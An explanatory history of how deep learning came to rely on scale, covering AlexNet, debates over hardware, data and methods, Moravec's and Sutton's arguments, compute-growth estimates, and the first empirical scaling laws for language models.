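The first large practical success came in speech recognition. In 2009 Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Hinton used a deep belief network to identify the basic sounds in recorded speech. It replaced Gaussian mixture models, a statistical method with far less capacity that had long been used for this task. Teams at Microsoft, Google and IBM then tried deep networks on larger vocabularies, and in 2012 Hinton, Li Deng and others from the four groups published their results together.

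In a comparison on recorded telephone conversations, the older system got 27.4% of the words wrong and the deep network 18.5% when both were trained on 309 hours of speech. The older system needed 2,000 hours to reach 18.6%. Switching to the deep network therefore reduced errors about as much as giving the older system six times as much data.

### ImageNet and AlexNet

Computer vision had no comparably large labelled collection until Fei-Fei Li's group published ImageNet in 2009. The group gathered pictures from the web and paid people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label them. The collection grew to more than 15 million images in about 22,000 categories. From 2010, an annual contest used a subset with 1,000 categories and 1.2 million training images. Its main measure was the top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label was not among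 a system's five best guesses.

The winner in 2012 was a University of Toronto network built by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, later named AlexNet after Alex Krizhevsky. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that it had 60 million parameters and 650,000 units. Five of its layers are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the image and use the same weights at every position. The last three layers connect every unit to all the outputs of the layer below. Training took five to six days on two gaming cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each, with about 90 passes through the 1.2 million images.

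The rule C ≈ 6ND does not work here, because a convolutional layer uses each weight many times per image. Counting layer by layer gives about 720 million multiplications per image in the forward pass, and about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP for the whole training run. Training GPT-3 eight years later took nearly 700,000 times as much compute.

AlexNet won with a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Its entry averaged seven networks, two of which had first trained on all 15 million ImageNet images. The 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports an error of 18.2% for a single network trained only on the contest images, and 16.4% for an average of five such networks. Extra data and averaging therefore contributed about 3 points of the 11-point lead. The runner-up also averaged several classifiers, which used Fisher vectors, or statistical summaries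 of hand-designed image features.

Most of AlexNet's ingredients already existed.

| Ingredient | Origin | What it contributed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backpropagation | 1970s and 1980s | Trained all eight layers together |
| Convolution | 1980s | Far fewer parameters to learn |
| Shifted, mirrored and recoloured images | Earlier work on digits and objects | Reduced overfitting |
| Training on graphics cards | 2005 to 2010 | Made a run of this size feasible |
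| Rectified linear units | 2010 | Training several times faster |
| Dropout | 2012, same group | Reduced overfitting |
| One network split over two cards | New in this form | Top-5 error 1.2 points lower than with a smaller network on one card |
| Response normalization | Variant of an older method | Top-5 error 1.2 points lower |

A rectified linear unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 for any positive input, which removes the small slopes that made gradients vanish. In a test on small images, a network with these units reached 25% training error six times faster than one with the hyperbolic tangent. Dropout sets each hidden unit's output to zero with probability one half during training, so no unit can depend on particular others. The network had more than a million training images, but without dropout it still memorised them enough to hurt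 its accuracy on new images.

Layer-by-layer pre-training had revived interest in deep networks, but neither AlexNet nor the plain networks at IDSIA needed it. Krizhevsky and colleagues left it out of AlexNet to keep the experiments simple, though they still expected it to help.

### Processors, data, methods or institutions?

Participants give different reasons for the return of neural networks. Patrick Winston of MIT, quoted in Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*, credited faster computers above all. In the prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, the AlexNet team wrote that deep networks had lacked both labelled data and computation, but in the epilogue they called ImageNet the essential missing ingredient. Such recollections can be inaccurate in their details. For example, the researcher who described the 2012 contest to Cardon and colleagues remembered error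 rates of 17% and 27%, each one or two percentage points too high.

Experiments that changed only some of the conditions are better evidence. MNIST dates from 1998 and backpropagation is older, so the 2010 result from IDSIA comes close to isolating the effect of faster hardware. With more computation, plain networks went from well behind the best methods to matching them. On ImageNet, every contestant had the same 1.2 million labelled images. The best published error on the 2010 test set before AlexNet was 25.7%, and AlexNet reduced it to 17.0%. Data alone therefore did not produce the improvement, and the telephone recordings support the same conclusion.

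The advantage of big networks was also clearer on large datasets. A big network could barely beat its rivals on 60,000 images of digits, but it beat them easily on 1.2 million photographs. The two tasks differ in more than size, so the comparison is imperfect, but it fits the crossing learning curves that Cortes and colleagues had warned about in 1993. LeCun was probably right to complain about the lack of data, and the field's standard benchmarks were too small to show it.

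Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, emphasises the kind of machine available. An idea wins this lottery when it suits the existing hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Ordinary processors suited neural networks poorly because they were built to carry out instructions largely in sequence, and Hooker calls the time between the invention of the main methods and their success "the lost decades". At Google, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012), in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, trained a network with a billion connections for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 ordinary processor cores. Hooker notes that a year later another team did the same task with two such cores and four graphics processors.

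This is good evidence that hardware affected when networks succeeded, but much weaker evidence that they beat an equally good idea that lacked a suitable chip. To show that, someone would have to build hardware for the losing methods and compare them again, and Hooker concedes that such alternative histories are hard to model. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) extends the argument to fashion, arguing that once a method looks superior on popular tests, more people refine it and its results improve further. That may account for some of the progress after 2012, when error on the contest fell by another factor of three in three years. It cannot easily explain AlexNet's victory, because until then vision researchers had put most of their effort into the rival methods.

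New methods also mattered, though less than hardware. Two of AlexNet's novelties lowered the error by 1.2 points each, which is small compared with its 8.7-point lead on the 2010 test set. Rectified linear units helped more than such figures show. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with networks this large using the older kinds of unit.

Institutions best explain which researchers were ready when the hardware arrived. CIFAR kept Hinton's circle together, and hostile reviewing probably slowed the spread of their ideas. According to the prologue to the reprint, a leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and others on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. But IDSIA, which had different funders, was training large networks on graphics cards two years before AlexNet. The short gap between the two groups'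 work suggests a shared cause, and the obvious candidate is cheap, programmable graphics cards. In 2007, Nvidia had released CUDA, which let people program its cards in a language similar to C.

The two groups have since quarrelled over credit. In 2015 Schmidhuber published a critique of a review article by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton. He complained that they cited one another heavily and neglected earlier work, including the deep networks that Alexey Ivakhnenko trained in the 1960s and Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 account of the method behind backpropagation. He has also stressed that IDSIA's convolutional networks won image-recognition contests in 2011. Hinton answered in 2020 that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation, but that he had made it popular by showing clearly that it could learn interesting internal representations.

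The record supports Schmidhuber on several of the dates. The AlexNet paper cites the IDSIA group and calls its own two-GPU design somewhat similar to theirs. But even if the IDSIA group's work came first, it was the ImageNet result that changed what most vision researchers did.

### Three hundred million images

Krizhevsky and colleagues predicted in 2012 that their results would improve with faster graphics cards and bigger datasets. Faster cards and larger networks soon followed, but for five years most vision researchers kept training on about a million ImageNet pictures. In 2017, Chen Sun and three colleagues at Google and Carnegie Mellon University tested the prediction about bigger datasets. Their paper, *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, took its title from the 2009 essay by Halevy, Norvig and Pereira.

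Sun and colleagues used an internal Google collection of 300 million images with 375 million labels. Software had assigned the labels, and about a fifth of them were wrong. They first trained networks on subsets of different sizes, up to the full collection, and then trained them further on standard tasks such as finding and naming the objects in a photograph. Performance rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase in data added about the same number of points. It was still rising at 300 million images, despite the errors in the labels. On one object-detection test, the score rose from 34.3 with ImageNet alone to 37.4 with ImageNet and the Google collection together.

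Banko and Brill had found the same shape in 2001 for the task of choosing between easily confused words. This line too must flatten eventually. A smaller network gained less from the extra images than a larger one.

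## Why did some researchers expect general intelligence from more computing power?

Larger networks and datasets had improved grammar checking, speech recognition and image recognition, but each result concerned a single task. Some researchers nevertheless expected machines to match people across most intellectual tasks once computers were powerful enough. Before 2020 they had no formula relating compute to ability, so they based this prediction on the size of the brain, the history of AI and how quickly computers were improving.

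### Moravec's estimate

The best-known calculation came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) started from the retina, because vision researchers had written programs that did similar work. He measured computing power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

1. The retina has about a million output fibres, each of which signals edges or movement in one patch of the image. It processes about ten images a second, which makes 10 million detections.
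2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec estimated that the machines running AI programs in 1998 had a speed of about 500 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS would take 17.6 doublings. By his account, computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. At those rates, they would reach 100 million MIPS in 2033, 2024 and 2016 respectively. Moravec predicted that home computers would have the necessary power before 2030.

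The last step of the estimate is the weakest because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per unit of volume as the retina, and that someone can write equally efficient programs for that work. Moravec's figure works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate one.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to do the same, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no independent evidence for that fraction, so the comparison adds little support for the estimate.

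Still, if computing power doubles every 18 months, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 100 moves the forecast date by only ten years. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, counted connections between neurons in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and arrived at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He nevertheless expected a $1,000 computer to reach it by about 2020. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) also used estimates of the brain's processing power, and made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote on his blog at the end of 2011 that he was keeping his forecast for human-level AI, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the mean.

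Moravec's hardware forecast was roughly right. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, can perform about 80 trillion floating-point operations per second. The comparison is loose, because the card reaches that speed only on highly parallel arithmetic. By the same measure, Kurzweil's date was too early.

No home computer yet matches a person across most tasks, though Moravec's deadline is still three years away. He estimated the computing power needed to run a finished program, and training one takes far more. He foresaw this difference and imagined manufacturers training robots on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own processor. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A machine running at Moravec's 10^14 operations per second would need about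 160,000 years to do that much computing, and one 1,000 times as fast would need about 160 years.

Moravec also had to explain why fifty years of AI research had achieved so little, which many of his colleagues took as a sign that intelligent machines were centuries away. He answered that the field had "marked time" for thirty of those years. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became 100,000 times as powerful, but AI groups had so little money that their programs kept running at about 1 MIPS, which he rated as barely insect power. After 1990 the computing power available to AI programs doubled every year, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive across country. If he was right, the early failures were weak evidence about whether AI was possible.

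### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued similarly in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of AI research the most effective methods had been general ones that could use more computation. Researchers kept building their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. This was satisfying and helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and a simpler method that relied on computation overtook these programs. Sutton considered the lesson bitter because researchers preferred the approach that lost.

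| Field | What researchers built in | What overtook it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Human understanding of the game | Deep search on special hardware, 1997 |
| Go | Human knowledge that reduced the need for search | Search, with learning from self-play, about 20 years later |
| Speech | Knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract | Statistical models from the 1970s on, then deep learning |
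| Vision | Edges, generalized cylinders, hand-designed features | Deep convolutional networks |

Sutton concluded that researchers should invest in search and learning, the two kinds of method that seemed to scale without limit. His examples support this fairly well as a prediction of which of two methods will be ahead in twenty years. The advice is less useful to someone with a two-year deadline, since Sutton himself held that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term.

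His examples don't show that computation is enough for general intelligence. In each case, researchers first had to find a method that could use the extra computation, and plain neural networks needed decades of work before they could do so. All four fields also have clear measures of success, such as a won game or a correctly transcribed word. Sutton chose the examples in hindsight and left out the general methods that researchers scaled up without success. The successful systems also used some human knowledge. Deep Blue had a large database of openings and endgames, and its builders worked with grandmasters to tune how it scored positions.

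Six days later the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that deep learning had only moved the human work elsewhere. People design convolution so that a network can recognise an object anywhere in the picture, choose the architecture and training procedure, and label millions of images. He gave the example of a self-driving car network that mistook a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would make this mistake, because people know that stop signs are red. Developers might one day teach a network this with a huge labelled dataset, but Brooks thought this would build in knowledge just as much as programming a sense of colour directly.

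The other half of Brooks's reply was about the resources that networks need. A person may learn from a handful of examples what a network learns from billions, and only very large companies could afford the computation for many of the new networks. The computers in self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts, while a human brain needs 20. Brooks also cited computer architects who thought the doubling time for computation on a single chip was increasing from one year to twenty.

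Later evidence favours Sutton on convolution. In 2020 a Google team led by Alexey Dosovitskiy trained image classifiers that didn't use it. They did worse than convolutional networks after training on ImageNet's million or so images, but better after training on Google's collection of 300 million. A network could therefore learn what people had been building in, but it needed far more data, as Brooks had warned. Brooks was also right that training would become too expensive for university departments. His worry about chips has not come true for AI so far. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023.

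Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as building in knowledge. Sutton counted only the contents of the program, while Brooks also counted the data. The distinction matters for large language models because they learn from text that people wrote, and their developers have often cited *The Bitter Lesson* in support of making them larger. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview by Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton took a position closer to Brooks's. He agreed that the models use massive computation, but said they are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and was surpassed.

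Patel objected that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience, since models trained this way were already winning gold medals in mathematics. Sutton answered that one could in principle start from human knowledge and add scalable methods later, but that in practice this had always turned out badly. He speculated that people had become unable to move on from the first approach. He also called the success of neural networks at language a surprise, and described his lesson as an observation about 70 years that need not hold for the next 70.

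### AI and compute

By the time Sutton wrote his essay, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez had measured how quickly AI's use of computation was growing. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) gives their estimates for 15 well-known systems, beginning with AlexNet. Where a paper gave enough detail, they counted the additions and multiplications needed for one training example, multiplied by the number of examples and passes through the data, and tripled the result to include backpropagation. Otherwise they multiplied the number of processors by their peak speed and the training time, and assumed that the run had achieved about a third of the peak. They could use both methods for some systems. The results below are in petaflop/s-days.

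| System | By counting operations | By processor time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet (images) | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| Neural architecture search | 22 | 31 |

"AI and Compute", a 2018 OpenAI analysis, estimated that training compute grew by a factor of 300,000 from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, in 2017. On the line of best fit, compute doubled every 3.4 months. The estimates aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which was accurate enough to measure growth that large.

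Moore's law accounts for little of this growth, since doubling every two years would have given a sevenfold increase over the same period. Custom chips helped, but Amodei and Hernandez attributed most of the growth to researchers who kept finding ways to run more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. This is a problem for Sutton's explanation that his lesson holds ultimately because computation keeps getting cheaper. Larger budgets depend on investors who expect a return, so they are a less dependable source of growth than cheaper chips.

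OpenAI later added estimates for systems going back to 1959, which show compute doubling about every two years until 2012. The addendum refers readers to Moravec's account of the same period, but the two are hard to reconcile. Doubling every two years from 1960 to 1990 would multiply compute by about 33,000, whereas Moravec wrote that AI programs stayed at 1 MIPS. The estimates for older systems are accurate only to an order of magnitude and cover only systems that learn, so they cannot settle which account is right for AI as a whole.

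Training compute did not keep doubling every 3.4 months. GPT-3 appeared 31 months after AlphaGo Zero, by which time the trend implied a training run about 550 times as large. GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, according to a count by Alex Lyzhov cited in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022).

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 systems and found slower growth than OpenAI had. Training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months from 2010 to 2022. They treated the largest systems, beginning with DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2015, as a separate group that started with far more compute than the rest and doubled about every ten months. For the years OpenAI had studied, their larger sample still gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, so OpenAI's measurement was sound. But OpenAI's data ended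 with DeepMind's Go programs, which were exceptionally large for their time and made the trend steeper. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that they chose the two groups partly by intuition. With only 16 large systems, the doubling time for that group could have been anywhere from 8 to 17 months. Epoch AI estimates that the compute for leading language models has doubled about every five months since 2020.

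### What people at OpenAI and DeepMind believed

Documents from before 2020 show that the few people often credited with an early faith in scale held a more qualified belief, which changed over time. Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the AlexNet paper who became OpenAI's chief scientist, left the fullest record.

In *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning* (2015), Sutskever argued that a neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, so a person who recognises a face in a tenth of a second uses at most ten steps in sequence. A large network with ten layers should therefore be able to do anything a person can do in that time. He called this only a plausible hypothesis, because real neurons might be more powerful than artificial ones. Finding the right weights would take a large labelled dataset and a very fast computer, and he described learning without labels as "completely mysterious". His claim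 about quick perception was strong, but it did not extend to general intelligence.

*Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) includes several of Sutskever's emails to Musk, then co-chair of OpenAI. In February 2016 Sutskever wrote, "We can't build AI today because we lack key ideas." He added that large clusters of computers were worth having but mattered less than the people who produced such ideas. By June 2017 he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. The difference was that researchers could now combine hundreds of processors on one experiment, whereas a large cluster had previously only let them run more small ones.

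A month later he wrote that the earliest and simplest ideas about AI, neural networks, had been right all along but had needed modern hardware. He still thought several key ideas were missing, such as how to make a system curious or able to cope with unfamiliar situations. But he expected researchers to find the right algorithms once they had enough hardware to run the relevant experiments in seven to ten days, and he thought less than $10 billion of hardware would ultimately be enough for AGI. He also predicted that within three years robotics would be "completely solved", AI would prove a long-standing open theorem and consistently win programming competitions, and chatbots would be convincing. By July 2020, only the prediction about chatbots had come close to being true.

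These emails are imperfect evidence because Sutskever was asking a wealthy backer to help pay for an increase from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors, and OpenAI chose which messages to publish during a lawsuit. But his remarks about missing ideas did not help his request, so they are probably sincere.

Later recollections are simpler than the emails from the time. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), the company's founders recalled realising in early 2017 that AGI would require vast amounts of compute and billions of dollars a year. The emails roughly support the date, but Sutskever's figure at the time was under $10 billion in total, with at most $12 million for the next purchase. The phrase "billions per year" appears in an email Musk sent in December 2018. Sutskever told an interviewer that his doctoral work had taught him that a very large, deep network with a lot of data would "almost necessarily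 succeed" (Beyer, in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*). More recently he has called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and only 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025), which fits his emails better than the idea that he was certain from early on.

Amodei has told interviewers that he noticed the pattern in 2014 at the Chinese company Baidu, where speech recognition kept improving as he enlarged the networks and gave them more data. He was more guarded in print in 2018, when he and Hernandez wrote that more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance in many current domains, but that massive compute sometimes only exposed the shortcomings of existing algorithms.

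DeepMind's Legg held his forecast by 2011, as his blog shows. Looking back in 2023, he told Patel that Kurzweil's book had persuaded him, around 2001, that computing power and data would both keep growing exponentially. DeepMind's use of computing power provides evidence from the time. AlphaGo Zero used more compute than almost any earlier system in OpenAI's analysis, playing games against itself. Sutskever, too, described self-play as a key path to AGI in 2017. His update to Musk that June covered video games, robotics and simulated wrestling, and none of the projects he described involved predicting text.

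## How were power laws found in deep learning?

When Legg and Sutskever made their forecasts, nobody had measured across a range of tasks how a modern network's error depended on data, size or compute. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, where Amodei had seen speech recognition improve with larger networks, made the first broad measurements of the effect of data. For *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), they trained networks for machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Villalobos dates the modern study of scaling laws to this paper.

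### Fifty years of GPU time

For each task, they took one of the best published designs, shuffled its training data and cut out subsets that roughly doubled in size, such as 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4% of the whole. A network that suits a small subset runs out of capacity on a large one, so they searched for the best network on the smallest subset and used its size to estimate the best size for the next. They then trained several candidates and kept the one with the lowest error on a common validation set. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time, and the longest single run lasted six weeks.

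On every task, error fell as a power law of the number of training examples.

| Task | Network | Measure of error | Exponent | Reduction from ten times the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | LSTM with attention | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | 26% |
| Predicting words | LSTM | Cross-entropy | 0.066 | 14% |
| Predicting words | Recurrent highway network | Cross-entropy | 0.070 | 15% |
| Predicting characters | Recurrent highway network | Cross-entropy | 0.094 | 19% |
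| Images | ResNet | Wrong first guess | 0.309 | 51% |
| Images | ResNet | Cross-entropy | 0.350 | 55% |
| Speech | Deep Speech 2 | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 50% |
| Speech | Attention model | Wrong characters | 0.296 | 49% |

Most theory predicted an exponent of 0.5 or 1, meaning that ten times the data would cut error by 68% or 90%. Translation networks of a fixed size came closer to these values. Models of 17 and 48 million parameters had exponents of 0.36 and 0.30 when the formula included an error floor, but they soon approached the limit of their capacity. The curve through the best model at each data size was shallower and continued for longer. The exponent also depends on how errors are counted. For the same image networks, it rose to 0.488 when a correct label anywhere among five guesses counted as a success.

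Changing the network or the training method moved the curves up or down but left their slopes almost unchanged. Four-layer LSTMs predicted words about 1.5% less accurately than two-layer LSTMs at every data size. Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step for each parameter, lowered the character curve by about 5% compared with the plain version, but the exponents were nearly the same, at 0.095 and 0.094. If this held for all designs, a researcher could rank them on a small dataset and trust the ranking on a large one, since parallel lines never cross. Cortes and colleagues had warned in 1993 that such rankings could change with more data. The designs that Hestness and colleagues compared were also similar to each other. For example, both of their word predictors were recurrent, and both speech systems relied on recurrent layers.

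They divided a learning curve into the same three parts as Villalobos: a flat start, a power law and a plateau. The flat start was clear in their image tests, where networks trained on fewer than about 25 pictures per category did little better than guessing. They saw the plateau only on toy problems. On real tasks, individual networks did level off, but because they lacked capacity. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours.

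On the largest subsets, some networks ended up above the straight line. The Baidu team took this as a sign of poor training and searched for better training settings. Larger batches and learning rates usually closed much of the gap. The extra search was reasonable, because a badly trained network doesn't show how well a network can do with that much data. But the team searched hardest where points missed the line, which probably makes the power law look a little cleaner than it would if they had searched equally everywhere.

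### One formula for model size and data

The Baidu method still required a search for the best network at each data size, including the most expensive ones. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, wanted to predict large runs from small ones alone. On six image datasets and three text datasets they trained networks at every combination of several model sizes and several data sizes, 42 to 49 combinations for each dataset. To enlarge a network they multiplied the width of its layers by a constant and left every training setting as it was. They then fitted

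error = a/n^α + b/m^β + c

where n is the number of training examples, m the number of parameters and c the floor. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula of 2022 has the same form. A second function, wrapped around this one, keeps the predicted error from exceeding the level of random guessing when the model or the dataset is tiny.

In one test on ImageNet, they fitted the constants to networks with at most a sixteenth of the full number of parameters, trained on at most an eighth of the images. The largest run they predicted needed roughly 128 times as much computation as the largest run in the fit. The predictions had a mean relative error of 4.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. On WikiText-103, a collection of 100 million words from Wikipedia, the mean relative error was 0.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.7%. Cortes and colleagues had extrapolated only in the amount of data, by a factor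 of five.

The formula also answers the question that the theory of the 1990s had left open, of whether to spend a budget on a larger network or on more examples. If computation is proportional to m × n, a 1% increase in either costs the same. The cheapest way to reach a given error is therefore the combination at which both increases remove the same amount of error:

α × a/n^α = β × b/m^β

Rosenfeld and colleagues derived this condition but did not test it by training a network of the recommended size. They named their fixed training settings as the main limitation, since a larger network may need different ones.

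### A network that was easy to enlarge

Baidu's language models were recurrent, which limited how far anyone could enlarge them. A recurrent network's state after the thousandth token depends on its state after the 999th, so a graphics processor with thousands of cores cannot work on all the positions at once. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, a design without recurrence.

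They replaced it with attention alone. For each token, a layer computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It compares a token's query with the key of every token in view by multiplying matching entries and adding the products. It then turns these scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the tokens' values. A few large matrix multiplications do this for the whole text at once, which graphics processors do efficiently. When the model is learning to predict text, a mask hides later tokens from each position, so one parallel pass over 1,024 tokens yields 1,024 predictions to learn from.

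Attention also links any two tokens in a single step. In a recurrent network, the error signal has to pass through every position between them, and Hochreiter had found that gradients vanish along the way. But the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the text's length. Attention still requires less arithmetic than recurrence when the text has fewer tokens than the layer has units, which was usually true of sentences in translation.

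The larger of two Transformers trained for 3.5 days on eight graphics processors and translated English into German better than any earlier system. Its training took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, about an eighth as much as Google's previous combination of several recurrent networks. All its layers have the same structure, so a developer can enlarge it by adding layers or widening them. In the version that later language models use, the number of parameters is about 12 × layers × width², so a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has about 1.5 billion.

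Text prediction was a convenient task for studying such a network because it needs no labels, and the web supplies far more text than any labelled collection could. Kaplan and colleagues added that people can express most reasoning tasks in language, and that even a tiny network learns something from text while the largest ones still have much to learn. The same measure of performance therefore works across more than seven orders of magnitude in scale.

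### Three laws for language

Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, and Sam McCandlish led OpenAI's 2020 study, with guidance from Amodei. They trained Transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had upvoted. A typical run had 250,000 updates of about 524,000 tokens each, for a total of 131 billion tokens, or about six passes through the full dataset.

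They left the embeddings, the tables that turn each token and its position into a list of numbers, out of N. Shallow and deep networks appeared to follow different curves when embeddings were included, but nearly all the networks fell on one curve when they were excluded. The team then fitted a separate law for each resource, in conditions where the other two were not limiting the model's performance.

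| Limiting resource | Fitted loss | Effect of ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 16% lower | 9,000 times |
| Tokens, D | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 20% lower | 1,500 times |
| Compute, C, in petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | 11% lower | 1 million times |

The percentages follow from the exponents. Increasing the parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, and increasing the compute tenfold multiplies it by 10^−0.050, or 0.89. By the first law, models with 15 million, 150 million and 1.5 billion parameters should have losses of 3.27, 2.74 and 2.30 nats per token. Their perplexities would be about 26, 16 and 10, meaning that each prediction is as uncertain as a choice among that many equally likely tokens.

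Power laws fit the measurements clearly better than the logarithmic curves that Banko and Brill, and later Sun and colleagues, had reported for accuracy. The two kinds of curve look similar over a short range when the exponent is small, but Kaplan and colleagues had data across six orders of magnitude in model size. The trend also held beyond web pages from Reddit. On books, Wikipedia and general web text, the same models' loss was higher by a nearly constant amount and fell with model size at almost the same rate.

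The compute law needed a correction for batch size, the number of tokens a model processes before each update of its parameters. A larger batch gives a more reliable direction for the update, but beyond a critical size the extra tokens add little information. The critical size doubles for every 13% drop in loss and reached 1 to 2 million tokens for the largest models. All the main runs used the same batch size, so some wasted more computation than others. The team estimated how much compute each run would have needed with small batches, which changed the exponent from 0.057 to 0.050.

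### Model size and data together

A developer rarely has unlimited data or an unlimited model, so Kaplan and colleagues also fitted a formula for both at once:

L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

Here α_N is 0.076, α_D is 0.103, N_c is 6.4 × 10^13 and D_c is 1.8 × 10^13. If D is unlimited, the second term vanishes and the formula becomes a power law in N. If N is unlimited, it becomes a power law in D. Unlike Rosenfeld's formula, it has no floor. These are the losses it gives, with the last row well beyond any model in the experiment:

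| Parameters | 2.2 billion tokens | 22 billion tokens | Unlimited tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million | 2.87 | 2.77 | 2.76 |
| 1 billion | 2.62 | 2.37 | 2.32 |
| 10 billion | 2.55 | 2.12 | 1.95 |

Increasing a model from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers the loss by 16% with unlimited text, but by only 3% with 2.2 billion tokens, because the larger model overfits. To avoid such a penalty, data should grow as N^0.74, where N is the number of parameters, so a model eight times as large needs about five times as much text.

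This is the reverse of what the Baidu team had found. In their tests on word prediction, the best model size grew as D^0.69, so doubling the model took about 2.7 times the data, compared with 1.7 times under the OpenAI formula. The OpenAI team noted the disagreement but didn't explain it. The two studies had measured somewhat different things. The Baidu team looked for the network with the lowest error on each dataset, after removing most of the usual protections against overfitting. The OpenAI team kept such protections and calculated how much text a model needs to keep overfitting negligible.

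The formula's inventors chose it partly because they assumed that overfitting shrinks in proportion to 1/D once the dataset is large. They admitted that they would have had little confidence in this assumption if the formula had not fit the data well. The formula fit poorly for the smallest dataset, where one pass through the text took only 40 updates.

### Shape and architecture

At a fixed number of parameters, the shape of a Transformer made little difference. The ratio of width to depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. A network with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3% of that of a network with 48 narrower layers. This removed most of the design choices that people planning a large model might have needed to test at full scale.

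Replacing the Transformer with an LSTM made more difference. LSTMs trained on the same text predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as Transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. Transformers, especially larger ones, made better use of text further back.

Baidu's finding that a better architecture shifts the curve without changing its slope has not held up in general. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the compute that an LSTM and a modern Transformer need to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much for a modest loss target and 29 times as much for a stricter one, so the gap widens with scale. In the same experiments, Adam's advantage over plain gradient descent stayed constant, as it had at Baidu. The LSTM's slower progress may not be due to recurrence itself, since *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a redesigned LSTM reaches a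 lower training loss than a Transformer for the same compute.

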